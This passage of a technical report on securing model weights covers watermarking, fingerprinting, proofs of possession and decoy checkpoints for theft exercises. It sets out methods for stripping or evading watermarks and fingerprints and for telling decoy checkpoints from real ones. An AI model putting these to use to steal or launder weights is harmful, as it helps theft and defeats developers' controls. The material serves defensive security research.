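Next they choose R weights at random from one layer of the model and give each of the 640 bits its own secret pattern of R plus and minus signs. They multiply each pattern by an amplitude γ = 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, then add the result to the chosen weights if the bit is 1 or subtract it if the bit is 0. With a million chosen weights, one bit changes each weight by 0.006σ. The 640 changes to any one weight mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.15σ.

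To read a bit, the developer multiplies each chosen weight by its sign in that bit's pattern and adds up the results. The original weights are unrelated to the pattern, so their contributions mostly cancel, while the mark's contributions all have the same sign. The 6 in the formula puts the sum about six standard deviations from zero, so the developer would misread an untouched bit roughly once in a billion reads.

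One more step is meant to protect the mark from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest. Brown and colleagues compute the gradient g on 2,048 tokens of ordinary text and remove the part of the mark, Δw, that lies along it:

Δw ← Δw − (g·Δw / ‖g‖²) g

The mark then has almost no effect on the model's error on that text, and training on similar text should not initially weaken it. The step probably does little to help the mark survive, though. A random pattern over a million weights is already almost at right angles to any given direction, so the step removes only about a thousandth of the mark's length. The mark must survive mainly because each bit is spread over so many weights.

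The whole procedure takes 0.1 seconds on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, once the weights and text are in memory.

### Checking the claim of full recovery

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on 1.2 million tokens at a range of learning rates and misread fewer than 3% of the bits. From this they conclude that the decoder recovers the whole payload without error, which does not follow. Han's *BCH codes* lists a code of length 511 with 448 message bits, one more than Brown and colleagues use, and it corrects up to 7 errors, or 1.4% of the 511 bits. An error rate of exactly 3% would mean about 15 errors on average, and if the errors were independent, decoding would succeed about once in 70 attempts.

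The padding could improve recovery. Of the 447 message bits, 319 are zeros that the developer put there, so a decoder that uses this fact has only 192 uncertain bits. Seven errors in 192 bits is 3.6%, and at a 3% error rate such a decoder would succeed 78% of the time.

The claim is probably still true, because 3% is an upper limit and the real number of errors was probably close to zero. The paper gives no exact error rate, but it plots the strength of the mark against the background noise, and that ratio hardly changed during fine-tuning. The noise would have to more than triple to produce 3% errors.

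The choice of code is still odd. Han's table also lists a code of the same length with 139 message bits, enough for the payload, that corrects 54 errors instead of 7. And a developer with only ten marked copies doesn't need to decode anything, because it can compare the bits it reads with the ten codewords on its list. Even at a 3% error rate, the right codeword would differ from those bits in about 15 places, and each wrong one in about 96 if the payloads were random.

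The small size of the test is a bigger worry. The same paper studies a theft in which the attacker compresses the weights drastically and then repairs them by training on up to a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as were used to test the mark. Brown and colleagues did not test the mark against this attack. They also marked only one layer and assumed that the others would behave similarly.

### Removing the mark on purpose

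Brown and colleagues say they did not test deliberate removal of the watermark. The crudest method would be to add random noise to every weight. By the formula above, the noise would have to be about two and a half times as large as the normal variation of the weights to cause more than seven errors in the decoder's input, and that much noise would wreck the model.

Rearranging the weights takes far less work than retraining them. *SELF* (2025), a paper on recognising models by their weights, describes how an attacker can reorder a model's internal channels and adjust the rest of the model to match. The model's output stays the same, but any method that looks for particular weights in particular places fails. The layer that Brown and colleagues marked is vulnerable to this attack because it takes its input from a row of artificial neurons whose order is arbitrary. If a thief shuffles them,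 the decoder's output will be meaningless.

A developer that has kept the original weights can undo a simple shuffle. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare each row of weights in the suspect model with the rows of the original and move it back to where it fits best. Their own watermark uses quantities that such rearrangements don't change. They report that it survived fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights), lower numerical precision, shuffling and several other attacks on three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They rate two earlier watermarks as unable to survive shuffling. That comparison includes no attacks by outside teams, which are usually stronger than those by a watermark's own designers.

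A thief can also hide a watermark by adding neurons that don't change the network's output. Some have weights of zero, some come in groups whose effects cancel, and others split the work of one original neuron between them. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reversed this by running sample inputs through the altered network to find neurons that were always inactive, cancelled each other out or had proportional outputs, then merging or deleting them throughout the network. The watermarks became readable again in every case. But these were image-recognition networks, and the method is unproven for language models because it does not carry its corrections through attention layers, which every major language model has.

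Longer fine-tuning weakens some marks. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested watermarks that a developer puts in a model's weights but detects in the text it writes. After 1,000 steps of further training, the paper's own method detected 60% to 66% of marked texts, while two older methods detected 17% to 39%. Detecting a mark in text is harder than reading it directly from the weights, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast Brown and colleagues' mark would fade.

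Replacing the marked layer altogether can require extensive retraining. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts its mark in the layer that turns a model's internal numbers into scores for the next word. When the researchers replaced that layer with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model was still much worse at predicting text than before. A thief with a large budget can instead train a new model to imitate the stolen one, so that it contains none of the marked weights. *SEAL* (2025) includes this among its standard attacks.

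The thief may not need to remove a weight watermark, because the developer can read it only with access to the weights, and a state that steals a model for its own use has no reason to publish them. If the thief offers the model as an online service, the developer can send it questions but can't inspect the weights. Some fingerprints can be checked this way, because the developer has trained the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten such schemes, acting as a dishonest host. They evaded eight completely, one in 94% of queries and the last in 65%, with little damage to the model's usefulness.

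At least one watermarked model has leaked. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked version of an old model. He did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. The files were still online when the article appeared.

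### A thief with several copies

When each copy has its own mark, a thief who takes two copies can compare them to defeat the marking. The simplest attack is to average the copies weight by weight. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) tested averaging on five systems that mark sound recordings. Averaging two copies made tracing fail in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials, and a failed trace could point to an innocent user. *BlackCATT* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that many participants train together, and designed its marks to account for averaging.

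No published test covers averaging against Brown and colleagues' mark, but the effect can be estimated. If two copies use the same chosen weights and sign patterns, their marks cancel wherever their codewords differ, and the decoder's output in those places is random. With random payloads, the codewords differ in about 96 places, so the result has around 48 errors compared with either codeword, and decoding fails. The developer could still compare the result with its list of codewords, since an innocent copy's codeword would differ from it in about 96 places rather than 48.

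Using different weights and patterns for each copy works better against averaging. When a thief averages two copies, each mark drops to half strength, from six standard deviations to three. The decoder should still misread fewer than one bit in 511, so both copies would be identifiable. This fails against three copies. If the chosen weights rarely overlap, at least two of the three copies have the original value at almost every position, and a thief who takes the middle value each time gets back the unmarked model. Guo and colleagues include this among the known attacks. To defend against thieves who compare copies, they add noise to the unmarked positions too, which hides where the marks are.

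### What a mark adds to an exercise

A developer can put decoy checkpoints with different marks in its training cluster, on its customer-facing servers and in its backups. If testers take one, the mark shows where it came from, which helps the developer check the route they used. Without the mark, testers may think they reached the training cluster when they actually read a backup connected to it, and the developer would then fix the wrong route.

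Most exercises don't need a full watermark. If the testers return the file unchanged, the developer can identify the copy by altering one weight in each decoy beforehand and recording each file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. For practical purposes, different files never share a hash. A watermark is worth the trouble when testers compress the decoy in a way that loses detail, as a real thief might, because any change to the file changes its hash.

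A watermark on the real weights can identify which copy was stolen, and possibly its date. A developer doesn't need a watermark to recognise its own model, because *AWM*, a method for comparing weight matrices, can determine whether one model descends from another without any mark. Marking a layer takes a tenth of a second, so a developer could renew the timestamps on a running server every hour. If a thief then copied the layers slowly from that server's memory, the timestamps in the stolen layers would show when each one was copied.

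The watermark doesn't trigger an alert when someone reads or copies the file, so the owner may not identify a stolen copy until months after the theft. A marked copy of the real weights is also still too dangerous to use as the testers' target.

Marking also complicates routine work. It gives previously identical copies different hashes, so software that checks every copy against one reference hash will report the marked copies as corrupt unless someone records the new hashes. Staff also need to update any scanner that searches outgoing traffic for pieces of the real checkpoint. If they exempt only the decoys or only the real copies from these checks, decoys and real copies will no longer trigger the same alerts in the exercise.

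### Proving possession without handing over the file

At the end of an exercise, the controllers need to know whether the testers got the whole checkpoint. The testers could send it back, but that means a second transfer of several terabytes and another chance for someone to intercept it. They could instead report the file's hash, but anyone who has seen the hash in a log can repeat it. Halevi, Harnik and colleagues (2011) showed in *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems* that this was a practical flaw in cloud storage. Some services let a user who supplied a file's hash skip the upload if the service already had the file, so an attacker who knew only the hash could claim the file and download it.

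Random checks let the controllers test whether the testers hold a matching copy of the weights without receiving any of it. The controllers divide their own copy into numbered blocks. After the theft, they pick 100 blocks at random and send the testers the block numbers and a fresh random value. For each block, the testers hash the random value followed by the block's contents and send back the result. The controllers do the same calculation on their own copy and compare the results. The testers can't prepare the answers in advance because they don't know the random value.

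Testers who hold only 90% of the blocks have a 0.9 chance of answering each check, so their chance of passing all 100 is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the file. For a two-terabyte checkpoint split into half a million four-megabyte blocks, 100 checks require reading only 400 megabytes.

Small gaps are harder to find. Someone with 99% of the blocks would pass 100 checks 37% of the time. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that checking 460 random blocks is enough to detect a 1% loss with a probability above 99%. Their method was designed to let customers check that a storage company still has their files. Customers who have deleted the originals need only a few kilobytes of stored data to do this. A developer still has its own copy, so plain hashes are enough.

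The proof has two weaknesses in a theft exercise. First, it shows that the testers can read the blocks, but not that they have moved the file. Testers who still have access to the developer's network could look up each block there when the controllers ask for it, so the controllers should cut off that access before sending the questions. Second, the proof requires an exact copy. Testers who used lossy compression would fail every check even if the model they rebuilt worked almost perfectly, and the controllers would have to use a watermark or a direct comparison of the weights instead.

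The first weakness can be useful, because testers who have reached the real weights can answer the same questions from inside the protected network and send out only the hashes, about 3,200 bytes for 100 blocks. That proves they could read the checkpoint without moving it out of the network. If the controllers ask for one hash of the random value followed by the entire file, the testers have to read all two terabytes, which also tests any alarm that responds to unusually large reads. Testing a limit on outgoing data still requires a large decoy, because the hashes are far too small to reach that limit.

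## Telling a fake checkpoint from a real one

A developer can recognise its own weights by comparing them with the original, but a thief has no original and must judge a checkpoint by the file's contents and surroundings.

### Believability and flatness

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) defines believability through an experiment. An adversary receives one decoy and one authentic document chosen at random, and has to identify the authentic one using only their contents. A decoy is perfect if the adversary is right half the time, as with a coin toss. If someone can write a program that does better, the decoy is imperfect.

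Bowen and colleagues also want decoys to vary, so that an attacker who already holds several known fakes still can't recognise the next one. The fake cloud keys that all shared one string of characters failed this requirement. Bowen and colleagues also require that decoys not interfere with ordinary work, which decoy weights could easily do. If a nightly job evaluates every new checkpoint in a directory, it will load a decoy full of random numbers and report absurd scores, and the staff will know which file is the fake.

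*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) describes a system that stores 19 fake passwords beside each user's real one. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real password in the list. A thief who steals the list and cracks all 20 entries still has to guess which one is real, and logging in with a fake raises an alarm. Juels and Rivest call a list of k entries perfectly flat if even the best guesser has only a 1/k chance of picking the real one. For a perfectly flat list of 20, a thief who tries one password has a 5% chance of picking the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

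Real lists are less flat. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes generating convincing fakes automatically as a much deeper problem than it looks. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (Reti, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that guesses succeeded 29.29% of the time against fakes made with Juels and Rivest's methods, and 15.15% of the time when a language model wrote the fakes. A 29% success rate is about what a guesser would achieve against a perfectly flat list of three or four entries.

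*PHANTOM* tries to make fake credentials more convincing by including the organisation's own service names, domains and database names. These tailored fakes scored 0.778 for believability, compared with 0.576 for fakes made from templates. Both kinds imitated the format of a credential almost equally well, so nearly all of the gain came from context. "Human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, but a formula produced these scores and no human looked at the fakes. The formula gave most weight to how well a fake fitted its organisation, which was measured partly by whether it contained the names the generator had inserted. The test also used simulated scanners and only 32 fakes of each kind.

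Such a score can prove little. *PHANTOM*'s recipe for a fake Amazon access key puts 17 characters after the opening "AKIA", where real keys have 16. Its scorer also checks for 17, so the fakes passed the format test even though they don't match Amazon's format. The finding about context is still plausible, and it probably applies to checkpoints too, since their names and locations have to fit the developer's habits.

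### One real checkpoint and nine decoys

Suppose a developer stores one real checkpoint among nine decoys. The thief inspects all ten, discards those that look fake and picks at random from the rest. The real one always survives inspection, and each decoy survives with probability q, independently of the others. If j decoys survive, the thief picks the real checkpoint with probability 1/(j+1). Averaging over every possible j gives

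P(real) = (1 − (1−q)^10) / (10q)

If every decoy passes the thief's inspection (q = 1), the thief has a 10% chance of picking the real checkpoint, the same as guessing at random. If half the decoys pass on average, the chance is 20%, so even mediocre decoys leave the thief wrong four times in five. If only a tenth pass on average (q = 0.1), the chance rises to 65%.

These figures depend heavily on the decoys failing independently. Decoys from the same script tend to share the same flaw, and a thief who notices it in one can discard all nine. If the nine either all survive (with probability q) or all fail, the thief picks the real checkpoint with probability 1 − 0.9q, which is 55% at q = 0.5 and 91% at q = 0.1. Nine copies of one fake therefore protect the real checkpoint much less than nine different fakes, which is the practical reason for Bowen and colleagues' variability.

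A thief can also test a stolen checkpoint on their own hardware without being detected, whereas testing a cracked password means using it, which raises the alarm. The thief could even take all ten checkpoints and sort them out later, although under a limit on outgoing data this would take ten times as long as taking one.

### Checks in order of cost

How often a decoy passes as real depends on which checks the thief can run. Bowen and colleagues sort insiders into four levels, from people who rely on a first glance to privileged experts who know that decoys exist and have the tools to analyse them. They regard fooling the last group as an open problem. The table applies the same idea to three kinds of decoy checkpoint.

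| Check | What the thief needs | Random numbers | Relabelled open-weight model | Older or weaker in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and location | Permission to list files and read job settings | Passes if well placed | Passes if well placed | Passes if well placed |
| Size | Permission to list files | Passes | Fails if the public model is too small | Fails if the size has changed since |
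| File header | Permission to read the start of the file | Passes if the developer writes a proper header | Usually fails, because the dimensions match a public model | Passes unless the design has changed |
| Statistics of the weights | One or more layers | Crude versions fail | Fails against a copy of the public model | Passes |
| Running the model | The whole file, working code and enough hardware | Fails | Passes simple tests, fails hard ones | Passes simple tests, fails hard ones |
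| Comparison with the public service | A running model and a customer account | Fails | Fails | Fails, and may match an older service |

A checkpoint's name is easy to fake, but a thief has better evidence. The settings of the system that serves customers point to the real checkpoint, and a training run leaves behind earlier checkpoints, logs and evaluation results. A file that nothing else refers to looks suspicious even if its name is convincing.

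Careless intruders may not check whether a file is fake. Bowen and colleagues lured visitors from web forums and chat channels to a honeypot containing decoy files with names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card". Nearly all of the 20 visitors opened a decoy among their first few files. But these visitors were opportunists and curious amateurs who had no reason to compare one file with another.

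The header of a safetensors file lists the name, dimensions and number format of every array of weights, so someone checking the file can learn the model's design by reading a few megabytes. But a developer can easily put a flawless header on a file of random numbers. An open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) is harder to disguise, because anyone can look up the number and size of its layers.

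A tripwire on file reads triggers an alert before an attacker can inspect the weights. Bowen and colleagues make the same point about decoy documents, which an attacker may have to open to find out whether they are real. A decoy checkpoint used as a tripwire therefore needs a convincing name, location and size. Further realism matters only if the thief gets a copy without triggering the alert.

The next check is whether the weights have the statistics of a trained model. Uniformly random bytes look nothing like trained weights, and random numbers with the right average and spread still differ from them in structure. The difference shows up in a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in each of its main directions. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, the singular values fill a predictable band, but training usually makes a few directions much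 stronger than the rest. A careful developer can fake this by giving a random matrix the singular values of a real one. The result is still useless as a model, and it would reveal very little about the original.

A thief who runs a fake checkpoint filled with random numbers can tell it is fake from the first sentence of output. But holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the thief also needs software that matches the developer's design. Few thieves could do this unnoticed inside the victim's network, so they will usually run the model only after the theft.

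A thief who has the model running can then compare it with the developer's public service. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a cheap way to do this. For $34.44 in total, Bruckner asked 165 models in four languages for things like a random number from 1 to 100, a colour or an animal, and recorded how often each answer came up. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked in English for a number, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time.

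To verify a model, Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. At the threshold where the false match and false rejection rates were equal, both were 7.3%. With about 120 one-word questions, both were 10.6%. A thief would do somewhat worse, because the same model gives slightly different answers on different companies' machines. When the two samples came from different providers, samples of the same model were closer than samples of different models 88% of the time, compared with 97% otherwise.

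The method also doesn't cover models that can't answer without a hidden reasoning phase. If the decoy is named after an unreleased model, the thief has no public service for that model to compare it with, but can still compare it with the developer's older services. A decoy that answers exactly like last year's model is probably that model under a new name.

### Detecting a relabelled open-weight model

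A developer could use an open-weight model under a false name as a decoy. It is free to download, it has the statistics of a real trained model, and the developer loses nothing if someone steals it. However, the thief can also download the original and, if the developer hasn't altered the decoy, identify it by comparing a single matrix. The developer would therefore at least have to fine-tune the model and rearrange its weights.

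*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses the term "provenance detection" for deciding whether someone made a model by modifying a known one or trained it from scratch. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that the weights alone can settle this. Its method relies on the random numbers from which training starts. A layer contains thousands of artificial neurons in an arbitrary order, and the test pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, one to one. If one model descends from the other, each neuron pairs with the one in the same position, but if the two started from different random numbers, the pairing is random.

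The test computes a p-value for each layer, the chance that two unrelated models would match at least as closely as the pair being tested, and then combines the p-values from all the layers. Of the 210 possible pairs among 21 models of the same design, 69 were related. The test identified all 69, with p-values so small that software often rounded them to the smallest number it could store. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from its parent. The test also linked miqu-1-70b, the leaked watermarked model, to Meta's Llama 2.

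False alarms seem to be as rare as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starts, then ran four tests comparing them at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

Shuffling the neurons defeats this version of the test, as it defeats some watermarks. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that pairs the neurons twice, using two different sets of signals from the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. The second version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were spread out as p-values should be, and its results were close to zero for every related pair. It still worked when the researchers replaced individual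 layers and retrained them from scratch.

A thief who has the file should test the weights rather than the answers, because answers do not reliably show which model a checkpoint came from. Zhu and colleagues found that some unrelated models produce outputs closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama does, even though CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2. Bruckner found that a model NVIDIA had built on Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Alibaba's Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Heavy further training had probably overwritten the Llama models' usual style of answering.

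A lightly altered model can be recognized from its answers. Bruckner reports that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, almost the same as the typical distance of 0.140 between two samples of the same model. He doesn't accuse anyone of fraud, and there may be an innocent explanation, but a thief who got that result for a stolen checkpoint would discard it.

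Tests with less clear-cut results need careful calibration. *TokenPrint* (2026) found an average raw similarity of 0.22 even between models with no documented relationship, so some resemblance does not prove that two models are related. *Stemma* (2026) judges methods by how many related models they find while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of unrelated ones, because a false claim of copying can do legal and reputational harm. *AttnDiff* (2026) also warns about accusations against honest developers.

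A thief who compares a stolen checkpoint with 50 public models, at a 1% false positive rate for each comparison, has about a 40% chance of at least one false match if the errors are independent. A false match could lead the thief to discard real weights as a decoy. If the test gives p-values as small as those Zhu and colleagues report, the thief can set a far stricter threshold and avoid this problem.

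There is less evidence on heavily altered models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares 120 pairs in its larger test, but only six pairs in its detailed one involve pruning, lower numerical precision or distillation (training one model to imitate another). Distillation is the most promising way to disguise a decoy. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it learned from another's outputs but started from its own random weights, so their test isn't designed to catch it. But making such a decoy requires a full training run, which removes the main attraction of using a free model.

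### The Pangu dispute

A public argument over a Huawei model shows what can go wrong with a weaker test. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published the paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices, which a model uses to relate words to one another. This gives four curves across the layers of each model. They then measured how closely the curves of two models correlate. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.7.

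Huawei's laboratory denied on July 5 that it had built the model by further training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the usual rules (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is evidence only about the code, which Huawei could have borrowed without copying the weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder noted.

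The correlation is suggestive, but nobody knew how often unrelated models score that high. Yoon and colleagues showed that their method recognises several acknowledged descendants, including one that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary model to Pangu's type of design. Those tests check whether the method misses real matches, but not how often it wrongly matches unrelated models. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to rule out a false match rate of several percent.

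Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested the method on a larger collection in a study of more than 110 pairs. It correctly gave high scores to models with a common ancestor, but the scores of independently trained models overlapped substantially with those of models from the same series, which differ in size but come from one developer's training process. Chen and colleagues' alternative separates these groups better. It uses the total energy of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For weights that average about zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so the two methods are nearly identical on the attention matrices. The improvement probably comes from the three additional matrices per layer that the alternative includes.

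Pangu's weights are public, so a matching test like that of Zhu and colleagues could be run on them and would be better evidence. It might not be decisive, because Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as in the longest further training that Zhu and colleagues reported.

Decoy makers can exploit the weakness of these tests. Yoon and colleagues' method reduces each layer to four numbers. A developer could fill a file with random numbers, give each matrix the same standard deviation as its counterpart in the real model, and get a correlation of almost exactly 1 between the two. A thief who relied on that test would be reassured that the file was real, even though it couldn't produce a sentence.

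### The price of a convincing decoy

Nine decoys with random weights, at two terabytes each, would cost only a few hundred dollars a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage, but a thief can tell they are fake as soon as he runs them. A decoy that passes that test has to be a trained model, and the better it performs, the more it is worth to a thief. A thief who wants a model to write attack software will test it on that task, and if the decoy does it well, he has stolen a model he can use.

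Using an older in-house model as the decoy is a compromise. The developer has already paid for it, it isn't publicly available, and its loss does less harm each year as better models become freely available. But its theft would still give the thief a model without safeguards, and perhaps some knowledge of how the developer designs and trains its newer models. A developer could also train a decoy that is competent in general but has never seen dangerous material. This would fool a thief who only chats with it, but would require another training run.

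Encryption makes a convincing decoy much easier to produce. Well-encrypted data looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. If a developer encrypts its real checkpoints, a file of random bytes of the same size is close to a perfect decoy in Bowen and colleagues' sense, because a thief can't tell the two files apart by their contents. The thief can't read a header, calculate statistics on the weights or run the model, and has to rely on the files' names and surroundings. This protection lasts until the thief gets the key. The developer also needs a record of which files are fake, and that record is itself a target. Juels and Rivest kept theirs on a separate, hardened server for this reason, and designed it so that a thief who read it would only undo the benefit of the decoys.

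### How much believability an exercise needs

The last three checks in the table are largely irrelevant to an exercise, because the controllers can tell authorised testers which file to take. A file of random numbers with a valid header, the right size and a realistic spread of values is usually enough. The testers should also have to obtain its decryption key in the same way as for the real checkpoint, because a thief could not skip that step.

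The testers should still carry out the checks a thief would make inside the network. A thief who opens the headers of ten checkpoints and samples a layer from each before copying anything leaves traces that defenders might notice. If the testers go straight to the file they were told about, the defenders lose that chance, and the exercise makes the theft look easier to hide than it is. The controllers can ask for the extra reads and tell the testers to assume every check succeeded.

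If the testers have to find the weights on their own, the names, settings and surrounding files must be convincing too. The weights can still be worthless, as long as nobody can run the model before taking it.

A developer could use such exercises to measure flatness by hiding one designated target among nine other fakes and counting how often testers choose it. But telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 80 independent attempts, far more than any developer is likely to buy from human red teams.

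## Human attackers and decoys in the Tularosa and Honeyquest experiments

Few researchers have had enough professional attackers to measure how people respond to decoys. The main exception is the Tularosa study, run mostly in 2017, whose organisers paid more than 130 red teamers to spend two days attacking a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe the design in *The Tularosa Study* and believe the experiment is the largest of its kind.

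### Four groups of red teamers

Each participant worked alone on an identical copy of the network, which had 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys. A decoy answered a scan almost exactly as a real machine would, but every attempt to log on or break in failed. About half of the participants were also told in their instructions that "There may be deception on the network." This warning went to some participants with decoys and some without, which made four groups.

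The researchers told participants to act as a hacking group that already had a foothold in the company and to learn as much as they could without endangering later operations. The researchers set no flags, because they wanted to see what participants considered valuable. In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022), Ferguson-Walter concedes that this left the task too open and made success hard to score. To reconstruct what participants did, the team recorded participants' keystrokes, screens, network traffic and messages to imaginary teammates.

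### Progress, detection and wasted effort

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) compared 123 of the 139 participants, excluding the rest for reasons such as faulty data collection or a late start. The table gives three of the study's measures of progress. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the researchers had left several machines vulnerable to it.

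| Group | People | Successful exploits each person reported (mean) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (mean) | People who copied out valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not warned | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warned | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, not warned | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys, warned | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

People made less progress when the network contained decoys. The differences in exploits and EternalBlue alerts were statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for copying out files, which is the closest thing in the study to stealing a checkpoint. Thirteen of 63 people copied files out when there were no decoys, compared with six of 60 when there were. This difference just missed significance (p = 0.055), although it is described as significant in the paper's discussion.

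Several other results are only just significant, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues ran many comparisons but omitted most of the null results for lack of space. The paper also contains small errors. It gives one p-value as 0.0034, although the chi-square value beside it implies about 0.034, and it reports a combined mean of 1.4 successful exploits for the two decoy groups, whose separate means are 2.3 and 1.9. The general finding is still believable because the published measures mostly agree and a separate experiment, Moonraker, which put the deception inside each machine, also found that fewer participants finished their task.

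It is harder to say how much of the effect came from deception, because the decoys also doubled the number of machines to examine. Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52% named a decoy, which is about what random choice among 50 real machines and 50 decoys would produce. The decoys passed for real machines but don't seem to have been especially tempting. Ferguson-Walter accepts that the extra machines caused some of the delay, but says that this is how decoys work in practice.

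In an earlier pilot, a three-person red team aimed 83% of its exploits at decoys, which made up only 19% of the machines. The team targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable, which at the time meant those running Windows XP. When the exploits failed, its members blamed their typing or their tools and did not suspect the machines.

In Tularosa, every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. Those who had not been warned about decoys set off their first alert after 21 minutes on average. But a single packet sent to a decoy triggered an alert, so scanning the whole network was enough to set one off. A thief who reads the real checkpoint's location in a settings file could go straight to it without touching a decoy. Tularosa also had no live defenders, so it did not test whether anyone would have acted on the alerts.

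Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, writing, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

### What a warning changed

In Tularosa, people who faced decoys and had read the warning made the least progress, although security staff have often assumed that decoys work only if attackers don't know about them. Warned participants touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, nine minutes sooner than people without the warning, and aimed Metasploit, a common attack toolkit, at twice as many decoys. But only 11 of them tried to log on to a decoy, by hand or through an exploit, compared with 22 in the group without the warning.

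Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning sent people hunting for the deception, and one participant reported wasting a lot of time this way. If so, the warned group made fewer logon attempts because it had made less progress overall. The warning could also have helped people by making them wary of committing to a suspicious machine, but any such benefit was small, since they still reported the fewest successful exploits.

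On networks without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect. People who read it reported fewer successful exploits (4.8 versus 8.4), but the number of EternalBlue alerts hardly differed. The warning may have had an effect too small to detect in groups of 28 and 35 people. Some participants believed in decoys that weren't there. One reported that the network "was filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on dead ends.

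Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy for a false warning about decoys to have much effect. On a working network, old mistakes and odd settings can look like traps. The pilot, run on a working research network, gives this some support. The red team attacked that network four times, about six months apart. Before the third attack, the researchers falsely told the team that the network contained decoys. The team spent a long time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys and never worked out that there were none.

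Before the fourth attack, the team received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. Its members still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what triggered an alert, and they avoided detection. This required them to use slower, older methods and stop sending packets across the network. The result comes from one team that could learn from three earlier attempts, and there was no control group. Still, it suggests that a developer loses little if a thief knows it uses decoys, and much more if the thief knows what triggers the alerts.

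The wording of a warning may matter too. The pilot team became more cautious after learning, before its second attack, that there were decoys and that it had fallen for them. The vaguer warning in Tularosa seems to have made people act sooner. Ferguson-Walter regrets the vagueness, because participants could interpret "deception" in too many ways, and recommends that future studies define the term. The effect was clearer for AI attackers in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), where a false warning reduced the number of real flaws an AI agent discovered.

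### Honeyquest and the pull of bait

A questionnaire is a much cheaper way to study bait. In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) showed people the kind of text an intruder sees during a break-in, such as a list of files or the technical headers a website sends with each page. Participants could mark any line as something they would attack or a trap they would avoid, and they numbered their marks to show what they would try first. Of the 174 screens, 80 were ordinary, 23 contained a sign of a real weakness and 71 contained bait.

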